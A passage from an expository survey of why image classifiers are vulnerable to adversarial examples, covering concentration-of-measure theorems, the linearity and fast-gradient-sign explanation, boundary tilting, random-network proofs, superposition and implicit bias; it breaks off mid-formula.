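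Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and that its errors form a cap around the north pole. Heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so the edge of the cap is at a height of about 0.042. This is close to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. A typical point is about 0.04 from the cap, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. An attacker who can move a point by 0.084 can reach the cap from 99% of the sphere.

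This does not happen in three dimensions. On a globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends about 11 degrees from the pole, and the straight-line distance from the equator to the cap's edge is 1.27 times the globe's radius.

A real classifier's errors need not form a cap, but a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality shows that a cap keeps errors farther from the rest of the sphere than any other set of the same size. Scattering the same 1% in small patches would bring errors closer to most points. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set of moderate size, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure.

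### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, turned this geometry into a classification task. One class was a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other was a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. A program could classify every point correctly by measuring its distance from the centre.

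The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. They then started from random points on the inner sphere and followed the gradient towards an error, staying on the sphere so that the right answer never changed. The nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

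They also proved a limit for every possible classifier of these spheres. If it classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve (2.33 for 99%). With one error in 10 million points, the limit in 500 dimensions is about 0.23. A test with millions of points can easily miss an error rate that low. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and all of them came close to the limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure. The design of the network made little difference.

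The limit doesn't make errors inevitable. One of the three designs squares its inputs, which suits the task, and with unlimited training points it learned to separate the spheres perfectly, leaving no adversarial examples. Trained on only a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 key coefficients were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs, and attacks still found adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

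In another test, Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. Its average loss improved, but its worst-case loss got much worse, and within 1,000 steps an attacker could find errors again. This supports the training-demands view, because training for a lower average loss introduced errors into a network that had none. Geometry explains only why those few errors were close to most inputs.

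### Other spaces

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to any sufficiently concentrated space. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than distance b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. In such a space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Suppose instead that at least half were farther than b from every error. Because these inputs make up at least half of the space, all but a share α(b) of inputs would lie within b of one of them. Errors make up more than α(b), so at least one error would also lie within b of one of them, which is a contradiction. Since the inputs within b of an error make up more than half of the space, all but a share α(b) of inputs lie within b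 of one of those, and so within 2b of an error.

The argument works for spheres, cubes, bell-shaped distributions and many other standard spaces. If the scale of the space stays fixed as the number of dimensions n grows, the change needed to cause an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For inputs made of independent parts, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find the nearby errors in a reasonable computing time. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs are concentrated in this way.

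### Theorems that include perfect classifiers

The results so far apply only to classifiers that make errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped this condition. They considered the cube of all possible images and a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of it, which must be true of every class but one. (Measurements of the regions that networks assign to classes come up with the two-class contest.) Let U be the greatest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, where 1 means that they are spread evenly. For a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer within an L2 distance ε is at least

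1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

This is the form that follows from their proof. The published statement contains a slip in the exponent, which later researchers corrected.

For evenly spread images, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3%. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a change of that length alters each number by less than one of the 255 brightness steps on average, while two random images are about 158 apart. No classifier of pure static could therefore be robust to L2 changes. The same formula covers the L∞ norm, but at the usual budget of 4/255 it gives no guarantee, even for static. Shafahi and colleagues found that a much better general guarantee for L∞ is impossible.

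The theorem applies even to perfect classifiers because it counts any change in the classifier's answer as a success for the attacker. But if a perfect classifier changes its answer, the right answer must have changed too. The turtle case was different because people still saw a turtle.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption that is closer to real photographs. They supposed that a smooth function, called a generator, produces images from a list of d random numbers. "Smooth" means that moving the list by a distance of 1 moves the image by no more than some distance L. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share whose label changes within a distance η is at least

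1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²)

When η = 2L, this comes to 83% of images for any classifier. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d, the number of entries in each list. If L is 1 and the images have about the same Euclidean length as the lists, 2L is a fifth of an image's length when d is 100 and a fiftieth when d is 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that if two classifiers rarely disagree on ordinary images, then for most images some small change will alter both classifiers' answers. This may be another reason attacks transfer between networks, besides the shared features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

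To compare the limit with real networks, the researchers trained a generator with 100 inputs on CIFAR-10. They calculated that a change of 10% of an image's length is enough to alter any classifier's answer on a quarter of the images. A change of about 0.02% was enough for a standard network, and about 0.2% for one with adversarial training, which was therefore still 50 times as fragile as the limit requires. The true limit may be lower, since the researchers thought their estimate of the generator's smoothness was cautious. With that estimate, though, the theorem accounts for only a small part of the fragility.

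The theorem also applies to human vision. If small changes to an image don't change how people classify it, as most of this research assumes, then photographs cannot come from a very smooth generator with very many inputs.

### Whether photographs fill the space

All four theorems depend on how the inputs are distributed, and photographs are less spread out than static. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and the images of a class share much of their structure. This makes U enormous in Shafahi and colleagues' formula. If each number in a 224-pixel image of some class can take only half of its full range, U is 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 182, which is more than the distance between two random static images. The class could still be vulnerable, because if every class were spread evenly over the same smaller cube, the original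 argument would work inside that cube.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubted that the number of dimensions was the main cause. They enlarged MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels on a side, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. A classifier with standard training was much easier to fool on the larger digits. Yet they proved that the best possible classifier is equally robust at every size if the allowed change grows in proportion to the image's width. Doubling the width doubles both the L2 length of a digit and the length of the change needed to fool the best classifier. Classifiers with adversarial training followed this rule closely, so Shafahi and colleagues attributed the extra fragility of classifiers with standard training to weak training.

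Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 pixels on a side with CIFAR-10 photographs. The two sets have almost the same number of dimensions, but the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They put this down to the greater variety within each class of photographs. They concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because every task has some limit on robustness, and that limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm used to measure changes to the image.

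Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets. Every two images from different classes were at least 2r apart, where r was much larger than the usual perturbation budget. On such data, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by giving each input the class of the nearest image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it stays within r of the original and more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

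This result is compatible with the theorems about errors. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so a classifier whose boundary lies halfway between them withstands any change shorter than 0.15. A classifier can avoid errors when the classes are separated, but if it makes any, concentration determines how close they are to correctly classified points.

Photographs in a dataset could also be far apart even if the classes they came from almost touched, so the distances between them are weaker evidence of separation than they appear. If a 3,072-dimensional sphere were divided into a northern and a southern class, for example, almost every point would be very close to the border, but a few thousand random points from each half would all be more than one radius apart.

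Other researchers have tried to estimate how concentrated real datasets are. For a given error rate, they look for a set that contains that share of the images and has as few others as possible within the attacker's budget. No classifier with the same error rate can be more robust than one whose errors form such a set. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proved that its estimate approaches the true value as the data increase. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) simplified the search by considering only half spaces, sets made up of everything on one side of a flat cut.

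Gilmer and colleagues had already tried one such cut on MNIST, across the direction in which the digits vary most. It marked off 1% of the digits, and the average digit was 6.59 away from that set. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. On MNIST, then, concentration allows a classifier to make about as many mistakes as that network, but with the mistakes five times as far away.

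Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a tiny region of the space of possible images. The images are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier labels some region of a class correctly even after any change of length ε, that region must still fit in the ball when thickened by ε on all sides. In n dimensions, the original region can therefore fill at most a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball. With ε = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, that is less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰. The region holding nearly all of the class's images must be about this small. If the regions of different classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

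Photographs seem to meet the first condition easily. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested it on photographs of seeds and food, and on pictures from ten AI image generators, by fitting a box around each class, rotated to match the directions in which its images vary. In a cube with sides of 1, the box around a class of seeds had a typical side of about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96. At the larger size, the box around all the seed photographs had a typical side of about 0.10, so each class also occupied a tiny part of the space that the whole set covered. With classes this narrow, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a probability below zero for changes of the size that fool real networks.

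The boxes may be too small, because the researchers had only 300 photographs of each kind of seed and made 100 altered copies of each photograph to get enough data. They also considered it impractical to check whether the classes of real photographs are far enough apart. Still, the theorems assume that each class is spread thinly over the space of possible images, and this is clearly false for photographs. The theorems therefore don't establish whether a robust classifier of photographs is possible.

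### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a version of the argument that avoids this problem. They took a single photograph and made many copies, adding random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number. They knew exactly how the noisy copies were distributed, because they had made them, and concentration of measure applies to that distribution. If any classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong, where μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within this distance of an error:

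−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 5.54. So when 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified, most of the noisy copies are less than a twentieth of that length from an error.

The theorem doesn't cover the original photograph, which is in the middle of the noisy copies. But if the classifier's boundary is flat, the same formula gives the exact distance from the photograph to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues compared this predicted distance with the distances to errors that attacks found in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the prediction was roughly right for most photographs. In one example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted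 any wrong answer found an error at only 0.024, where the network answered "indri", a kind of lemur.

The relation also held for most of the networks trained to resist noise or attacks. Adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error mainly by reducing errors in noise. One exception was a hardened MNIST network, which resisted small attacks better but was no more accurate in noise. Several defences that later attacks had broken did not improve accuracy in noise, which suggests that measuring this accuracy is an easy way to check new defences.

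This is the strongest surviving form of the geometric view. Given how often the network fails in noise, it explains why errors are so close to an image, without assuming any unusual kink in the network's boundary. It doesn't explain why the network fails in noise through which people can still recognize the image. On the training-demands view, the network fails because standard training includes no such noise, but adding it only partly solves the problem. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images, it classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

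### Larger images are easier to attack

In practice, fragility does increase with the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on their three collections, using four designs, four image sizes from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, and either no defence or one of three defences. Their larger images had more real detail, unlike the enlarged digits. For each collection and size, they took the most robust network and measured how large a change an attacker needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

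They measured the change as the average squared change per number. Between the smallest and largest image sizes, this fell about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for the AI-generated pictures. If the images filled the cube evenly, the total length of the necessary change would stay the same, and the average squared change would fall 39-fold because the largest images have 39 times as many pixels. For the best possible classifier of digits enlarged by duplicating each pixel, it would not fall at all. The measured falls lie between these two cases. They came from trained networks, which may be far from the best possible classifiers, so we can't tell from them how much of the fall was unavoidable.

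The same researchers examined targeted attacks, like the one on the turtle. If images filled the cube evenly and a classifier divided it equally among 1,000 classes, an attacker who could change an image enough to reach some wrong class would need to add at most about 1.5 to the L2 length of the change to reach a chosen class. That is very little compared with the cube's diagonal of 388. Real photographs don't meet these assumptions either, but the extra length needed in the experiments was still modest. At the largest size, a targeted attack needed a change 1.5 to 2 times as long, on average, as an untargeted one.

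Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the effect of image size comes from geometry, from the structure of real images or from neural networks themselves. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses geometric results called isoperimetric inequalities to prove that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random.

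## The view that fragility is built into neural networks

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms that would support the network-property view: networks may be too close to linear, nearly every setting of their weights may be fragile, or they may pack too many features into too few dimensions. If better training could remove the fragility in any of these cases, the mechanism may explain how networks fail, but the training-demands view may still explain why nobody prevented the failures.

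### Small changes that add up

When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, they guessed that the examples lay in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, much as fractions are scattered among the real numbers. They suspected that the pockets arose because deep networks are highly nonlinear. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued instead that networks fail because they are too linear.

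A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's n numbers by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most ε. The most harmful change adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so that every pixel pushes the score the same way. If m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, the score moves by

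ε × m × n

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the effects on the score would cancel. For weights of similar size, the score would typically move by only about ε × m × √n. The aligned change therefore moves the score √n times as far, which is about 388 times for an image of 150,528 numbers.

For example, if each pixel value can change by up to 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, and the average weight is 0.01, changes with random signs move the score by about 0.06, while changes whose signs match those of the weights move it by 23.6. Since a difference of 5 between two scores is decisive, this would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' strong random noise did less harm than their faint alterations.

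Deep networks aren't linear, but the paper argues that their designers keep them close to it because such networks are easier to train. The most common nonlinear function in modern networks, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is linear on either side of zero. If a network is nearly linear around an image, the gradient gives the attacker the right sign for every pixel at once. The paper turned this into an attack that needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method:

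change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

On MNIST digits, with an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, this single step raised a network's error rate to 89.4%. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks trained from different random starting weights didn't help. An attack on the whole group caused errors on 91.1% of the digits, which is evidence against the idea that the errors come from quirks of individual networks.

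Linearity might also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If every network resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce, different networks should make similar mistakes. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A strongly nonlinear classifier, whose units respond only near a stored pattern, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

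The paper treats the weakness as avoidable. It notes that a network with enough hidden units can represent almost any function, including one that resists these attacks, but that standard training doesn't require it to learn one. When the researchers added attacked digits to the training data, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size was almost useless, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, as the difference between n and √n would suggest.

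The 17.9% applies only to the one-step attack. Attacks that take several steps still fool networks trained this way, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) note in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. More nonlinear designs were hard to train. The 2014 researchers added units that square their inputs, but every network this made nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training images. They hoped that better training methods would make such networks practical.

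### Whether linearity is enough

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the argument compares the attacker's change with random noise, when it should compare that change with the score itself. If the pattern in an image lines up with the weights, the score also grows in proportion to n, so the attacker can change it by the same fraction however many pixels there are.

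To check this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels on a side, which multiplied the number of pixels by more than 50. A linear classifier got 2.7% of the digits wrong at either size. To fool it on 99% of them, an attacker needed a change with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Multiplying 4.6 by the increase in width gives 33, which is close to the measured 31, and the altered digits looked much the same at both sizes. Shafahi and colleagues later proved a similar rule for the best possible classifier of enlarged digits.

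Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each 100-by-100-pixel image, the left half was random static, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier ignored the static and gave every pixel in the right half equal weight. Moving an image from the black class to the classifier's boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it further turns that half white, so people would change their answer at about the same point as the classifier.

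A linear classifier's boundary is where its score is zero, and the L2 distance from an image to that boundary is the absolute value of the image's score divided by the length of the gradient. In this task, the distance for a black-sided image is about 35, or 87% of the image's length. If the weights were random, the distance would typically be about 1% of that length. Both classifiers are linear and have 10,000 inputs, so linearity and a large number of pixels can't explain why only the second is fragile. It is fragile because its weights are unrelated to the image, so its score is small compared with its gradient.

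Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, and they found a way to calculate exactly where each piece begins and ends along a line between two images. They drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to copies altered by the fast gradient sign method. If the linear explanation were literally true, each image and its altered copy would lie on the same piece. Instead, the lines crossed many pieces, usually more than lines of the same length in random directions.

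Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at each original image with the gradients along the way, because crossing pieces wouldn't matter much if they all had nearly the same slope. The average difference was more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to be robust had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, so these networks were more linear around the images. If excessive linearity caused the problem, one would expect them to be less linear.

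The one-step attack still works on ordinary networks, but it only requires the score to keep moving in a harmful direction, even if the slope changes. The finding that robust networks are more linear also fits the distance rule, since a network can be nearly linear around an image and still robust if its gradient is small compared with its score.

### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin proposed, as an alternative to the linearity explanation, that a classifier's boundary can lie close to the images without affecting its accuracy. Photographs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a classifier relies heavily on a direction in which the images barely vary, almost all of them will stay on the same side of the boundary as before. But the boundary is now close to them in that direction, so an attacker can push an image across it with a small change.

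Let θ measure how far the weights lean, so that a classifier at 0° ignores the low-variance direction and one at 90° uses nothing else. Let s be the standard deviation of the images in the low-variance direction divided by their standard deviation in the direction the classifier used before. For data that follow a bell curve, tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the classifier's answer on this share of images:

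(1/π) × [arctan(s × tan θ₂) − arctan(s × tan θ₁)]

If s is 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the answer on only 0.2% of images, so measured accuracy on clean images would hardly change. But the tilt brings the boundary to about a sixth of its former distance from a typical image.

Tilting can make a classifier more accurate, as relying on measurement B did in the invented example. Tanay and Griffin distinguish such cases from tilting that results from overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training set, and brings no benefit on new images.

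They produced the harmful kind by replacing 5% of the images in their half-static task with pure static. They let one linear classifier get some training images wrong in exchange for a wider gap between the classes, a form of regularisation. Its weights ended up about 3° from the ideal ones, and fooling it still took a clearly visible change. A second classifier had to fit every training image, including the static. Its weights ended up about 87° from the ideal ones, and faint, noise-like changes fooled it. Nakkiran's network for black and white images became fragile in much the same way when it was trained until it fitted the wrong labels.

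When a classifier was trained on real images of 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation in seven steps increased the angle between its weights and those of the simplest classifier from about 4° to about 83°. The simplest classifier compares an image with the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy on new digits was highest at an intermediate angle, so some of the tilt improved accuracy, and better training could have avoided the rest.

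This remedy worked only when the classifier received raw pixels. Tanay and Griffin also tried it after a standard preprocessing step that rescales the images to vary equally in every direction. Directions that had contained almost no variation now counted as much as any other, and changes of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool the regularised classifier. Deep networks transform their inputs many times, and Tanay and Griffin said they didn't know how to regularise them effectively, or whether it was possible.

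*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training stops the decision boundary from tilting along directions of low variance. If so, tilting is poor evidence that fragility is built into neural networks, because it depends on what training rewards and also occurs in linear classifiers.

### Networks with random weights

Several theorems leave out training by studying networks whose weights are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, as they usually are when training begins. Each network has one output, and the sign of that output is its answer. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these theorems in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They showed that for almost all such networks of a certain shape, and almost any input, moving the input a short distance along the gradient flips the answer.

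Daniely and Schacham's theorem, unlike those about high-dimensional images, applies to any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They argued that the cases where one exists are the ones that need explaining, because people can do the same tasks without being fooled.

Bubeck and colleagues' proof for two-layer networks shows most clearly why the answer flips. Their network has k hidden units and computes

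f(x) = (1/√k) × [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + a₂ψ(w₂·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)]

Here each w is a list of d random weights with a total length of about 1, each a is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the nonlinear function, also called the activation function. The input x has d numbers, scaled so that its length is √d. The proof then has three steps:

1. The output is small. Each hidden unit contributes a number of about size 1 with a random sign, so the k contributions mostly cancel and add up to about √k. Dividing by √k leaves an output of about 1.
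2. The gradient is large by comparison. Its length is also about 1, so moving the input by one unit in the best direction changes the output by about as much as the whole output.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby. For smooth activation functions, it changes by only about 1/√d for each unit moved, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a few units it therefore stays almost the same.

Moving the input a few units along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the output towards zero, must then carry the output past zero. The input's length is √d, so this step is only about 1/√d of that length, or roughly 0.26% for an image of 150,528 numbers. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that the same direction, or its opposite, would work for every input, because the direction depends only on the weights. They present their theorems as support for the linear explanation, since the last part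 of the argument shows that the network is nearly linear around each input.

Later papers extended the result to more kinds of network. Daniely and Schacham's proof required each layer to be much narrower than the one before, and Bubeck and colleagues had covered only two layers. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved the result for any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

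Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network can compute an almost constant function, giving nearly every input the same answer. Such a network therefore has no adversarial examples, but it is also useless as a classifier.

All of these networks are fully connected, so each unit receives every output of the layer before it. Image classifiers are usually convolutional and apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely covered convolutional networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*. The proof considers all the inputs made from one image by rotating the vector of channel values, such as red, green and blue, in the same way at every position. If the activation function is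 symmetric about zero, a random network gives each answer to exactly half of these inputs. Concentration of measure then implies that nearly all of them are close to an input that gets the opposite answer. A separate argument covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

That proof doesn't show how to find the adversarial example, and the distance it gives shrinks as the number of channels grows, rather than the number of pixels. A colour photograph has three channels, for which the formula gives a distance greater than the length of the image vector.

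Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to about 1/√d of the input's length, where d now counts every number in the input. They used the same three steps as the earlier proofs, and a single gradient step finds the error with at least 95% probability. Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU because it has a corner at zero. They conjecture that the result also holds for the ReLU, which the earlier theorems for fully connected networks do cover. The theorem also limits how much the number of channels can grow from layer to layer and requires more input channels as images get larger, whereas ordinary classifiers start from three colour channels and usually expand them to many more.

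The most important limit of all these theorems is that a statement can be true of nearly all networks without being true of any useful one. A network with random weights classifies turtles and rifles no better than chance, and training is a search for the rare weights that do better.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, then attacked 1,000 digits scaled to a length of 28. For most digits, a change of only a few units was enough to fool the network, and the theory's unit of distance at that scale was 1. So training had not made these networks much more robust than the theory would predict for random ones, but they may have been fragile for a different reason. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear around their inputs, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that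 ordinary ones do not.

Training could also invalidate the first step of the proof. A random network's output is small because its weights are unrelated to the image, so their contributions cancel. Training relates the weights to the image, and in the half-static task it made the distance to the boundary 87% of an image's length instead of 1%. The random-network theorems show that a network starts out fragile and that fragility can arise without any special property of the data. Whether training removes that fragility depends on which weights it tends to produce, which is discussed under the view that ordinary training misses robust networks.

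### Features that share space

The most recent version of the network-property view comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network compute. Researchers in this field often describe a layer's activity as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in the space of the layer's outputs, and how far the activity extends in that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. (Ilyas and colleagues used the word more broadly, for any function of an image.) A layer with 20 outputs can fit only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

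Overlapping features interfere with one another. If feature i has strength aᵢ and its direction overlaps with feature j's by cᵢⱼ, the network registers aᵢ × cᵢⱼ of feature j that isn't in the image. When few features are present, these false signals stay small, and the network can learn to ignore anything below a threshold. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing each one's sign so that they all add to the same false signal and push it past the threshold.

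The effect can be strong. If a layer stores 100 features as directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is at least 0.2. Suppose an attacker can change the strengths of the features by a total L2 length of δ. Applying the whole change to the target feature raises the target's signal by δ. Spreading it over the other 99 features in the best proportions raises the target's signal by about 2δ, while a random spread would typically move it by only 0.2δ. As in the linear argument, many small contributions add up because the attacker has aligned them.

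In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between this interference and adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link more thoroughly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They started with toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct all 100. These networks store more features when the features are rarer in the training data, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. They measured superposition as the number of stored features per dimension.

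They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared from 100% to 10% of the time, and attacked each network with a change 10% as long as the average input. They measured vulnerability as how much the attack increased the reconstruction error, compared with the same attack on a network without superposition. Vulnerability generally rose as features became rarer and superposition increased, but it dropped at one point, where the network had arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs being attacked, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks with more superposition look more robust, and so hide part of the effect.

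Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse direction by training new toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on the same data. In the examples they examined closely, the average interference between features was about half as large. The new networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others, in which case the number of features per dimension would not by itself determine how fragile a network is.

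Real image classifiers are harder to test because nobody knows all their features or can set the amount of superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, and only with an indirect measure. They took versions of ResNet18, a common convolutional network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet either without attacks or with attacks limited to an L2 budget of 1, 3 or 5. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, on the outputs of ResNet18's main stages. More superposition should make the activity harder to rebuild, since there are more features to find and they overlap more.

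When autoencoders could use the same number of features at once, they reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Attacked images also activated more features than clean ones. In the last stage, an attack with many steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, so the increase depends heavily on the kind of attack.

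Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct. The work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. If adversarial training makes a network drop features that an attacker can easily reverse, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition falls as a side effect. The ResNet18 results fit this account as well as they fit the idea that interference causes the fragility. The toy networks are better evidence for interference because their inputs contain no class labels and no features that are more fragile than others, although these networks reconstruct lists of numbers and don't classify images.

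Interference also does not easily explain why attacks transfer between networks. Crawford and colleagues found attacks that worked across copies of a network, and interference could explain these only if separately trained networks overlapped their features in similar ways. If each network arranged its features differently, interference would fit better with the very faint attacks, which mostly affected only one network.

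Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. Adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy networks, so training can at least partly remove this mechanism too. If superposition is the main cause, they expect a more robust network to lose some capacity because it stores fewer features. However, a network with more dimensions could store the same features with less overlap, so a robust network might need to be larger rather than less accurate.

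## The view that robust networks exist but ordinary training misses them

A large network can fit the same training images with many different settings of its weights, and some settings may be far more robust than others. If they all have a low loss, the training procedure determines which one the network ends up with. Researchers call a procedure's tendency to reach certain solutions its implicit bias, and they often use it to explain why large networks perform well on new images. On this view, the same bias keeps gradient descent from reaching robust networks that exist. A weaker version holds that training could find them, but only with more data, a larger network or more computation.

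### A robust and a fragile solution to one task

Nobody can yet write down a fully robust classifier of photographs, so theorists study artificial tasks where they can write one down. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied images that fall into k clusters in a space of d dimensions. Each cluster's centre has length √d, and any two centres are nearly at right angles. Each image is a cluster centre plus random noise. All the images in a cluster share one of two labels, so each class contains many clusters, as an "animal" class might contain turtles, dogs and birds.

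For example, take 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with 50 in each class, and ignore the noise. Each centre has length 100, and any two are about 141 apart. No classifier can withstand changes much longer than about 71, half that distance, in both classes.

A robust network for this task has one hidden unit per cluster. If μ is the cluster's centre and x is the image, the unit computes

ReLU(4 × (μ·x)/d − 2)

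The unit outputs 2 at its own centre and zero at every other centre, where the number in brackets is −2. The last layer adds the outputs for one class and subtracts those for the other. A small change to an image affects only the one active unit, and an attacker has to move the image by 50 to reduce that unit's output to zero. Frei and colleagues prove, allowing for noise, that flipping the answer takes a change longer than √d/8 when d is large.

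A fragile network can do the same job with two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(sum of (μ·x)/d over class +1) − ReLU(sum of (μ·x)/d over class −1)

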